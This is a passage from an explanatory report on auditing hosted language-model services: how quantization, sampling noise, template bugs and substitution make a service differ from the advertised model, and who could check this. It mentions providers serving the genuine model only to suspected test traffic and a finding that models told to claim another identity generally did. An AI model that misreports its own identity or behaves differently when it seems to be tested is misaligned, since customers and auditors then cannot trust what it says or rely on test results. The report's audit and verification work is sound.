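# Auditing deployed AI services after the fact: who could check them and what customers could be assured of

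## What customers of an AI service pay for and cannot see

Most people and companies that use a large language model do not run it themselves. They send text to a company that does, and they pay for the text that comes back. That company knows which files it loaded, on what hardware and with what settings, but its customers know only what is on the price list. An audit after the fact compares answers the service has already given with what the advertised model should have produced.

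Up to three businesses can be involved in inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer. The developer trained the model. The provider, which may also be the developer, runs it for customers. A reseller passes customers' requests on to another provider, sometimes to give unofficial access to a closed model. Researchers call these unofficial services "shadow APIs" (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another). The roles are most visibly separate with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI developed the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a comparison of eleven providers serving it, including Amazon and Microsoft's Azure. Each has its own endpoint, the address at which one provider serves one named model.

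Users of open-weight models often rent access to them too, because the models can still be expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official deployment guide for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the guide, the smallest installation for 8-bit weights and long inputs takes 16 data-centre GPUs.

### How a request becomes text

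A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure turns those scores into a choice. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the procedure that most modern serving software uses. The software first strikes out unlikely tokens, for instance all but the *k* with the highest scores. It then adds random noise to the scores that remain and takes the token with the highest total:

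chosen token = the *i* that maximises ℓ_i + T · g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token *i*, g_i is a random draw for that token, and T is the temperature. At T = 0 the random draws have no effect, and the software always chooses the token with the highest logit. A higher T makes the software more likely to choose other tokens. If there are only two candidates, with logits of 2 and 1, it chooses the first 88% of the time at T = 0.5 and 73% of the time at T = 1. A pseudo-random generator produces the draws from a starting number called the sampling seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

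With the seed and temperature fixed, the same request should always return the same text, but often it doesn't, because computers round numbers. In finite precision (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a server adds numbers depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then builds on a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same input through the open model Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs. A customer who gets two different answers to the same request has therefore learned nothing about the provider's honesty.

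### What quantization saves

A model's parameters are numbers, and a provider has to hold all of them in memory. Quantization means storing or computing those numbers at lower precision. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in a 16-bit version and an 8-bit version that has 754 billion parameters and is meant to be cheaper to serve. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the parameters alone take up about 1.5 terabytes. At 8 bits they take up 754 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 377. Using less memory lets the provider run the model on fewer GPUs and often return answers faster.

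A quantized copy keeps much of the original model's ability, according to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, but its probabilities for the next token shift a little. Many engineers accept that tradeoff openly. In *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), published by the vLLM project, which makes widely used serving software, a team from the company DaoCloud describes running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. The model's name includes the format.

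### The name in the reply is a claim

An API reply can include a model's name, but the provider controls that field and can run one model while returning the name of another. Wu and colleagues call such names "claims rather than cryptographic attestations". An attestation is evidence from hardware or cryptography that the provider ran the computation it stated. Asking the model itself helps little. When Cai and colleagues asked several open models to identify themselves, the models gave at best a family name and a developer. Direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity generally worked.

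The model's name also describes only part of what a customer is buying. Wu and colleagues divide the specification of an advertised service into five parts: the model family, the exact version, the numerical precision, the sampling and serving settings, and the behaviour of the interface, such as the format in which the model calls outside tools. The name "GLM-5.2" on a price list covers only the family and perhaps the version.

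The customer sees the text and the bill. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, costs 2 dollars per million tokens sent and 10 dollars per million tokens received, according to the Russian-language kv.by news item *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-6.1 Sol*. The customer cannot tell from the token count on such a bill which weights produced the text.

Some services also return token probabilities, which are much more informative than the text alone. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that seven returned probabilities, for anywhere from one token to the top twenty, while Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none. Providers can also reduce such access, as several large ones did when they removed or restricted a feature for adjusting logits after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full set of scores.

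Customers also get status notices, but these can contain little detail. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported "degraded performance" in three parts of its API. The notice was posted minutes into the investigation and gave no cause, and readers could not tell from it whether the answers had become worse or only slower.

### Five ways to depart from the promise

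Wu and colleagues sort the ways in which a service can differ from its specification into five cases, running from innocent to adversarial.

Operational differences arise when an honest provider loads the right weights but runs them differently. In the gpt-oss-120b comparison, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a mathematics exam through each provider, with reasoning effort set to "high". Six providers had a median score of 93.3%, while Azure had 80%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an older version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at "medium". Microsoft fixed the problem, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%. Tool calling is especially prone to such problems. Moonshot AI tested companies serving its Kimi K2 model and found that some had only 61–72% similarity to the reference.

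The offence in undisclosed quantization, if there is one, is failing to tell customers about it. DaoCloud's team put "NVFP4" in the name of its 4-bit version of GLM-5.2. A host that ran the same file and listed it as plain GLM-5.2 would be concealing the quantization, even if it thought the difference too small to mention. Willison found that CompactifAI, which scored 36.7% in the gpt-oss comparison, openly advertises "highly-compressed versions" of open models in its press release.

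Intermittent degradation means that a service usually runs close to the specification but occasionally does not. In 2026, users of Z.ai's GLM-5 saw garbled text and repetition in long programming sessions. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, an unsigned summary of the company's own account and so a weak source, attributes the problem to software that reused slots of working memory before earlier data transfers had finished. Engineers could not reproduce it on an ordinary installation because it appeared only under heavy load. Such faults barely change average performance. They matter most for long tasks, because a job that makes hundreds of requests is more likely to hit at least one fault.

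Substitution means serving a different model from the one named. The obvious motive is money. A provider that charges for Llama-3.1-405B but runs Llama-3.1-70B holds about a sixth of the parameters in memory and keeps the savings. Cai and colleagues also mention that a provider may reroute requests to a less busy variant when the requested model is overloaded. The customer's invoice looks the same in both cases.

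The most adversarial case is a provider that treats suspected tests differently from other traffic. For example, a host could use the genuine model to answer questions from a well-known public benchmark and a cheaper one to answer everything else. Its published scores would be excellent, but ordinary customers would never receive the service that was tested.

An outsider can measure a divergence, meaning a difference between a provider's answers and those of a trusted copy, whatever its cause. Identifying which of the five cases applies is much harder. Wu and colleagues state that text alone cannot prove which component changed, or whether anyone meant to change it.

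### Faults without dishonesty

Caution about inferring intent is warranted because serious faults also happen to providers with strong reasons to avoid them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three bugs that lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic was both the developer and the provider. It runs Claude on three families of chips and also sells it through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

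The first problem was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming option with room for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread load across its servers caused more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share was lower on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September, six weeks after the error began.

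On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured some of its servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimisation on these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and a programmer might see an obvious syntax error in the code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

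The remaining bug was in the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's models compute probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler for TPUs could carry out some operations at 32. Two parts of the program could then rank different tokens highest, and the best token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which it judged unnecessary. The removal exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the highest-scoring tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back there on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but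 rolled the code back there too as a precaution. Anthropic does not say what share of requests was affected by this bug or by the misconfigured servers.

If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently of one another, a customer who sent 100 would have a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted. At 16%, a customer who sent ten would have an 83% chance. But the misrouting was not independent, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". A user who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there, while others saw no problem, so customers' complaints contradicted one another. Customers who received a degraded answer also might not have recognised it.

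Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, told customers on 12 September that the company had found the root causes. The postmortem, published on 17 September, stated that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but customers had no way to check it or the percentages.

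A comparable disclosure came in April 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company traced a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | In effect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shortened waits, at some cost in quality |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the clearing on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
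| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Hurt coding; one evaluation later showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic again does not say what share of requests was affected. The company deliberately cut reasoning effort, explained the change in a dialog inside the product, and reversed it when users objected. All three changes were in the software between the user and the model, and Anthropic says the API was unaffected.

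### Where an audit after the fact fits

A provider can also catch such faults by testing a candidate version before release and by monitoring the live service. Testing before release can find faults before most customers depend on the new version. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations at this stage and deployed to small groups first, but it still missed the bugs of 2025. Such tests could not have covered a load-balancing change made weeks later. Live monitoring is the quickest way to find a fault because the provider can see all the traffic and the machinery behind it, but customers learn only what the provider chooses to tell them. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

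An audit after the fact starts from a record of the prompt, the answer, and the settings used. The auditor compares this record with a reference implementation, which is a trusted running copy of the specified model. An audit that uses only the answers is an output-level check, which someone without access to the provider's machines can carry out. Auditing after the fact comes too late to help anyone who has already relied on a bad answer.

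Cai and colleagues define a provider as honest if P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y, where P_spec is the probability that the specified model gives that answer and P_actual is the probability that the service does. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because rounding differs between machines and an honest provider on different hardware would fail the test given a large enough sample. Karvonen and colleagues instead ask whether benign numerical noise alone could explain the discrepancies, and they measure that noise on deployments they already trust.

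Anthropic's two incidents show the limits of such a check. In August 2025, an outsider would have needed a trusted copy of the model to compare Claude's answers against, and Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. In March 2026, comparing the API with even a perfect reference would have revealed no fault, because the API was carrying out Claude Code's requests as specified.

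## The case for outside checks, and who could run them

The argument for letting outsiders test AI services has four premises:

1. Providers sometimes depart from what they promise, by choice or by accident.
2. Customers seldom notice without help.
3. Reputation and the provider's own monitoring leave many of these departures in place.
4. An outside check costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all four claims are true, someone other than the provider should test the service. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others, and the last one depends heavily on how many customers use the test result.

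### How often services depart from the promise

In 2026, three academic teams published tests of services that resell access to closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs using fingerprinting, which compares a service's characteristic answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official model.

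Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers to recognise models from their answers to 55 questions, then tested ten resellers. When the team queried GPT-5 directly through OpenAI, the classifier attributed 97% of the answers to GPT-5. The share was only 13% at one reseller and 35% at another, but at three others it was within three percentage points of OpenAI's.

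*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official ones. It flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of the ten that did not. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best.

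None of these teams drew a random sample, and unofficial resale is probably the worst part of the market. A flag also doesn't always mean a breach because, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out, a reseller may have disclosed that it adds instructions to requests or falls back on another model. Lin and colleagues looked for such disclosures in the resellers' documentation and found none.

Accident seems to be the more common cause among established hosts of open-weight models. OpenRouter, a platform that routes customers' requests among many providers, has scored every tool call it handles since August 2025. A tool call is a model's request to use an outside program, such as a search engine. In *Auto Exacto*, a post on the company's blog, Oliva (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to parsers, the code that turns the model's text into a usable command. He reports no measurable effect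 from quantization alone. OpenRouter depends on these providers for its business, so it has a reason to be charitable to them, but the vLLM case described below fits his account.

### What customers notice

Some shadow APIs are much less accurate than the official API. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-flash on medical exam questions and measured 83.82% accuracy through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Anyone with the answer key would notice the difference immediately, but people who ask a model a medical question usually don't have one.

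The same team found 187 academic papers that used shadow APIs, 116 of which had been peer-reviewed. Many authors and reviewers, who might be expected to check more carefully than most, had accepted a model's name without documentation of how requests reached that model. The papers' results may still be correct.

Checking the bill does not help much either. Wu, Zhao and colleagues found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The team could see account balances at six services, and at all six the charge matched the reported usage to the cent. One of the six also reported surplus tokens, so its customers paid for them even though their invoices would have looked correct when checked against the price list.

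Customers do notice some failures, as Claude's users did in August 2025. But they couldn't tell whether the model itself was weak or was being run badly, or whether a problem was general or just one customer's bad luck.

### Reputation and self-monitoring

Providers with a reputation to protect have good reason to serve the right model, but many shadow APIs have no such reputation. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 of these services and found that anonymous individuals ran 15 of them. Only one of the 17 had a valid corporate registration, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

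Reputation works better as a check on large companies, if somebody measures the fault. Microsoft quickly repaired its Azure deployment after Artificial Analysis published a low score for it, which is evidence that concern for reputation can prompt a repair. The case also supports outside testing, because customers had no comparable figure until then.

Providers' own monitoring misses faults too, as Anthropic's did in 2025. OpenRouter's data suggest the problem is wider. According to Oliva, when the platform began sending requests first to providers with better records, tool-call error rates fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from roughly 8% to about 1%. These are the company's figures for its own product, but if they are even roughly right, some providers had been failing on a large share of tool calls while others served the same model more reliably.

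### What a check costs and what it saves

Sending test questions is cheap. In Lin and colleagues' billing comparison for GPT-4o, about 139,000 input tokens and 201,000 output tokens cost $2.27 through the official API. The main expense is paying someone who can design the test and interpret the results. An audit that replays answers token by token also needs a running copy of the model.

Tests can also harm honest providers. *AgentProv*, a 2026 paper on auditing services that use tools, reports that the hidden instructions providers add to prompts can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. The paper proposes comparing tool choices instead, but any test will have some false positives, and an honest company loses business when it is wrongly flagged.

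A check pays for itself if

p · d · N · L > C + (1 − p) · f · H

Here p is the chance that the service differs materially from its specification, d is the chance that the test detects this, N is the number of customers who use the result, and L is what each saves by knowing. On the other side, C is the cost of the test, f is its false positive rate, and H is the harm of a false accusation.

With invented but moderate numbers (p = 5%, d = 80%, L = 50 dollars, C = 500 dollars, f = 1% and H = 10,000 dollars), one customer acting alone can expect to save 2 dollars, against a total cost of 595 dollars. The check breaks even at 298 customers and saves 20,000 dollars at 10,000 customers. So a check costs more than the harm it prevents for most individual customers, but much less than the harm it prevents for all the customers of a popular service combined.

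Results also go out of date. Wu, Zhao and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of those changes may be noise in the test, but in either case a single clean result gives less assurance than a series. Testing monthly costs twelve times as much as testing annually.

### Three objections

Providers have more access to their own systems than any outsider, so they can object that they are better placed to monitor them. But even excellent internal monitoring may give customers no reason to trust it. Outside results are also useful to providers, since a comparison with other hosts can reveal a fault that looks normal from inside. Oliva writes that providers tend to fix problems quickly once OpenRouter points them out.

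Another objection is that a published test invites providers to tune their systems to it. Providers do care about their scores. Novita AI's *Comparing Kimi K2 0905 API Providers* advertises the host's 96.82% similarity to the official service. Customers benefit if a host raises its score by repairing its parser, but tuning does harm when the host recognises the test questions and treats them specially. *KBF* (2026), which tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge, therefore requires questions that resemble ordinary requests and that an auditor can easily replace. Keeping some questions private also helps. The objection is a good reason to keep changing the test, but not a reason to stop testing.

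The strongest objection is that customers need good answers and don't particularly care whether a model matches a reference. A company choosing a host for its help desk may well prefer a slightly altered model that is faster and works well enough. A quality ranking is enough for that purpose, and Oliva notes that one host running a model at 4 bits outscored others running it at 8.

But some customers do need the model they named. Someone who has spent months testing an application on one model needs to keep getting that model, even if the replacement is more capable. Researchers need the named model even more. Zhang and colleagues measured how often services gave harmful answers and found scores ranging from about 0.23 points below the official score to nearly double it, so a safety paper based on either extreme would describe the wrong model.

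A service can also differ from the one advertised without scoring worse on quality. Lin and colleagues held five long conversations with GPT-4o-mini on each service to test whether it remembered facts from the beginning. The official API passed the last two memory checks once and twice out of five. One reseller passed both four times out of five, but reported none of the token reuse that the official service showed. The team suggests that the reseller may have been serving another model or managing the conversation differently. Average scores also barely change if a host sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) gives as a reason not to rely on benchmark scores alone.

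### The possible auditors

| Who | Access | Motive | Conflict of interest | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Their own prompts, answers and bills | They bear the loss | Slight; some may want a refund | High for each, since each repeats the work | High |
| The developer | The original model, its settings and its test data | Protecting the model's name | Often sells a competing service | Low; it already has the reference | Partial over rivals, none over itself |
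| Resellers and routing platforms | Live traffic through many providers | Keeping customers | Earn money from the services they judge | Low per check | Partial |
| Academics and benchmark firms | Ordinary accounts | Publication, or sales of data | Firms may also sell to the companies they rank | Moderate | Usually high |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract grants, perhaps internal records | Fees | Strong if the audited company pays | High | Depends on who hires them |
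| Public bodies | Ordinary accounts, plus records where the law gives them that power | Protecting consumers | Slight, though governments buy AI services too | Moderate to high, from taxes | High |
| The provider | Everything | Fewer complaints | Reports on its own failures | Low | None |

The provider and the developer know the most about a deployed AI service, but they also have the most at stake in the result of an audit. Academics are more independent because they have little to gain from a particular answer, but they have less access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods assume access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders to a hosted service don't have.

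Academics have done much of the careful testing so far, but their results are of limited use to someone choosing a service now. Lin and colleagues disguised the names of all ten resellers and called their measurements a snapshot. Commercial monitoring sites do publish named rankings, but Wu, Zhao and colleagues reviewed public descriptions of such sites and found too little about validation and false positives to treat the scores as guarantees of a model's identity.

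A paid auditor could have inside access and report regularly on companies by name, but only if the audited company does not choose the auditor or approve the report. A public body avoids that conflict of interest and may be able to demand records. Its legal powers and the accreditation of auditors are part of the question of what assurances customers can enforce.

Several parties should probably share the auditing. Developers and routing platforms are best placed to test often, because developers already have the reference and platforms already have the traffic. Academics or public bodies could check a sample of those results and, especially, test the developer's own service.

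### Who pays, and whether the contract allows it

Every customer can use a published audit without paying for it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to commission one. With the numbers above, a customer would need about $15,000 at stake before it made sense to pay alone, and a business that does pay may prefer to keep the findings from its competitors.

In practice, developers pay for testing to protect their models' reputations, routing platforms pay to keep their customers, and universities use research grants. Developers test hosts of their own models, platforms test the models their customers use most, and academics often publish once and move on, so a less popular model at a small host may never get tested. A routing platform could fund some of the missing tests by charging every listed provider a small fee. Honest and careless hosts would both pay, and no host could pick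 its own auditor.

An outside auditor also needs an account, which is subject to the provider's terms. The academic teams bought access as ordinary customers. Lin and colleagues used only public interfaces, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues registered individual accounts. Zhang and colleagues did not tell the shadow services about the audit, because a warning could have changed how they behaved. The requests were ones any customer might send.

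Publishing the results is riskier. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark scores, and a provider with such a clause could close an auditor's account or threaten to sue. Terms differ, so an auditor has to read those of every service in the sample, including the official API that supplies the reference. Shadow APIs often have no written terms, but the official providers prohibit the resale of access, so an auditor who tests a shadow API is buying from a seller who is already breaking the official provider's terms.

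Disguising the names reduces the legal risk but removes the information a customer most needs. Getting permission beforehand would be better. A large customer can ask for a contractual right to test and publish the results, and a routing platform can make testing a condition of being listed.

### Moonshot's verifiers

Moonshot AI has taken developer-run testing unusually far. In 2025 it began publishing comparisons of the companies that host its Kimi models because, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025), customers tend to choose hosts on speed and price and overlook differences in accuracy.

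The verifier sends a fixed set of conversations to a host, each with a list of tools that the model may use, and compares the result with Moonshot's own API. It measures whether the model called a tool in the same cases. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made, and the similarity score combines them:

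F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A host with 81.96% precision and 85.24% recall scores 83.57%. A separate figure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

Moonshot published results for named hosts, dated 15 November 2025. Its pass mark for similarity was 80% for one version of the model and 73% for another, K2 Thinking. Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%, both below either pass mark. Schema accuracy ranged from 71.96% to 100%. On K2 Thinking, the host Fireworks formatted every tool call correctly but made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot (1,703 against 1,958).

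The pass marks are low because the official service doesn't reproduce its own outputs exactly either. The K2 Thinking results list a similarity of "≥73%" for Moonshot's own faster "Turbo" endpoint, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of a host's answers are wrong.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows what can lie behind a bad score. An engineer loaded the genuine Kimi K2 weights into vLLM and ran the verifier. He got 218 successful tool calls, where Moonshot's API had made 1,286. He traced the failures to three faults:

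- Kimi's prompt template needed a setting that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passed on only settings that the template declared explicitly, so it silently dropped this one. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list into the prompt as if it were text.
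- The parser expected the label on each tool call to have a particular form. When the model used a slightly different one, the parser crashed and threw away a valid call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. The weights had been correct from the start, but to an outsider the first run might have looked like a crude substitution.

Yet 318 of the 1,325 calls still failed the format check, partly because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that it can call only the tools offered. The API also relabels old tool calls before the model sees them. Neither feature is part of the published weights. The verifier thus measures how closely a host matches Moonshot's *service*, so a host that ran the weights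 faithfully with standard software would have lost points for lacking these features.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in that result because it sells access to the same models. If a rival fails, some of its customers may move to Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the verifier as a tool for transparency, but also promotes the official API as giving "a major performance boost" in tool calling.

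On the other hand, Moonshot helped repair vLLM, which its competitors use, and was working with the vLLM team to add the Enforcer. It also released the test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for an open-source testing toolkit, lets anyone run 2,000 of the conversations, half of the full set. The rest are harder for a host to prepare for, but outsiders cannot check Moonshot's results on them. Hosts have also run Moonshot's tests. According to Tabbit, a secondary and rather weak source, Fireworks measured its own service and Moonshot's and found only minor differences.

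In 2026, alongside its K2.6 model, Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and that many of these came from hosts using the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot fixed the settings on its own API, then compared other hosts and found that differences were widespread. The new verifier has six tests:

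| Test | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Confirms that the host enforces the required settings, such as temperature; a host must pass before going on |
| OCRBench | Five-minute check that the model can read text in images |
| MMMU Pro | Checks how the host prepares varied images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Mathematics problems with very long answers, which expose memory faults and damage from quantization |
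| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-calling comparison from the earlier verifier |
| SWE-Bench | Full programming tasks; not released publicly, because it needs a special isolated environment |

According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a correct host should pass the settings check every time, with no failed requests. Long mathematics problems are a sensible choice because a short quiz would miss a fault that appears only after thousands of tokens.

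Moonshot says the whole process took about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. That is about 240 GPU-hours, or $480 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A customer testing a remote host would pay for tokens instead.

Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before launch. This may help customers more than any later ranking, but it lets Moonshot influence which of its competitors are ready on the first day. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts too, but the scores in the announcement are only for its own API: 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro.

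Those figures are a target for other hosts, but they don't show customers whether Moonshot's own API still runs the published model, because the verifier uses that API as its reference. Someone outside Moonshot with a copy of the weights would have to check that.

### Other developers and the routing platforms

MiniMax, another developer of open-weight models, has a similar scheme, which it calls "vendor-agnostic". The version in EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* has 102 prompts and looks mainly for symptoms of faulty deployment, such as Russian letters in answers to questions asked in other languages, phrases that repeat over and over, and replies that contain reasoning but no answer. A host that runs the model correctly should score at least 98% on tool calls, but with so few prompts it could miss that mark by chance. If all 102 counted towards the score, a host that fails on 1% of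 calls on average would miss the mark about 8% of the time.

Routing platforms can act on results as well as publish them. On Hacker News, punkpeye, who runs the gateway Glama, wrote that he had removed all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". He gave no evidence in that comment. If he was right about some of them, the honest providers lost their listings too, because he had no good way to tell which were lying.

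OpenRouter's approach is more discriminating. According to its *Auto Exacto* documentation, the platform ranks hosts for every request that involves tools, using their speed, tool-call errors and scores on two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of simulated conversations with an airline's customers. Each benchmark run goes to one named endpoint, and the platform publishes the scores. Hosts that do badly move to the end of the list but are not removed. Customers who sort by price to find the cheapest host bypass the ranking and get no protection from it.

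For each model and benchmark, OpenRouter sets a threshold two standard deviations below the median score of all endpoints over roughly the first 21 days of testing. If the median is 80 and the standard deviation is 4, OpenRouter demotes a host when its score over the past 32 days falls below 72. The method needs no access to the original weights, and it works for any model with several hosts.

But those first weeks are a poor time to set a standard when the model is new. Oliva himself observes that hosts differ most just after a model's launch, while their software is still catching up. That wide early spread lowers the threshold, which OpenRouter then keeps fixed. A fault that many hosts share would be even harder to detect. If most hosts had run Kimi K2 on the version of vLLM that dropped the template setting, the median would have fallen too, and a host that ran the model badly would have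 looked normal.

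## Stating the claim and choosing a reference implementation

OpenRouter's thresholds can show that a host does worse than other hosts of the same model. To show that a host broke a promise, an auditor needs a specification detailed enough for another engineer to build the same service. If the specification is wrong, or the reference implementation doesn't follow it, an honest host can fail the audit.

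### What the specification has to state

Karvonen and colleagues define a specification as covering the model's architecture and weights, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. A chat service's specification also needs to cover the software that handles text before and after the model. A chat template, a short script supplied with the model, joins the system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) and the messages into one string, with markers for who is speaking. A tokenizer splits that string into tokens. After the model answers, a parser picks out any tool calls.

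| Part | What to write down | False accusation if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact revision of the files | The auditor loads a newer revision than the host did, and the difference looks like substitution |
| Precision | Bits used for the weights and for working memory | A host that openly runs at 8 bits fails against a 16-bit reference |
| Tokenizer | Its revision, and whether the service returns tokens or only text | The auditor cuts the returned text differently and blames the host for the mismatches |
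| Chat template | Its revision and settings | The model receives a badly formatted prompt and seems less capable |
| System prompt | The full text, including any default | A default instruction shifts every answer, as a different model would |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, filters, and the defaults for requests that set none | A higher default temperature looks like a damaged model |
| Tool-call format | How the service writes, checks and restricts calls | A parser throws away valid calls, and the model seems unable to use tools |

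Some of these gaps have larger effects than the breaches an auditor is looking for. The PyPI documentation for *token-difr*, a free auditing package, lists typical effects on the match rate, which is the share of a provider's tokens that the reference would also have chosen at temperature zero. A difference between 8-bit and 16-bit precision lowers the rate by 1–3%, a different prompt format by 1–5%, a different system prompt by 5–20%, and a different model by 20% or more. These are rules of thumb, and the documentation doesn't report an experiment to support them. If they are roughly right, a forgotten system prompt lowers the match rate more than undisclosed quantization does, and can lower it almost as much as a different model. Even converting text back to tokens lowers the rate by 1–3%, because the tokenizer doesn't always split a text into the same tokens the model originally produced.

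Karvonen and colleagues ran into several of these problems when they tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Silicon Flow's answers diverged from the 16-bit reference about as much as an 8-bit copy would, which matches the 8-bit service it advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The team inspected their outputs by hand and found that both used an earlier version of Llama's chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The team did not try to separate that effect from others, so the result is not evidence that either host ran a worse model.

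Sampling defaults matter too. Most services let customers set top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share, such as 95%. In the same study's controlled runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the reference settings ruled out 0.04% of the tokens that an honest copy produced at temperature 1.0, but 0.85% of those produced at 1.1. An auditor who wrongly assumed a default of 1.0 would rule out about twenty times as many tokens from a host that was correctly using its documented default of 1.1.

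Providers often leave out some of these details. The auditor can ask the provider for them, or can build a reference for each plausible reading of the claim and report a breach only if the service fails against all of them. For example, two template versions, each with and without the default system prompt, make four references. Testing against all four protects honest hosts but gives a dishonest host four chances to pass, so it is better to get an exact statement first.

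### Debugging Kimi K2

The vLLM engineer who tested Kimi K2 had the right weights but got only 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's own API. In his log, 3,705 of about 4,000 conversations ended in ordinary text, compared with 2,679 on the official service. The model rarely started a tool call, which suggested that the problem was its input rather than its ability to use tools.

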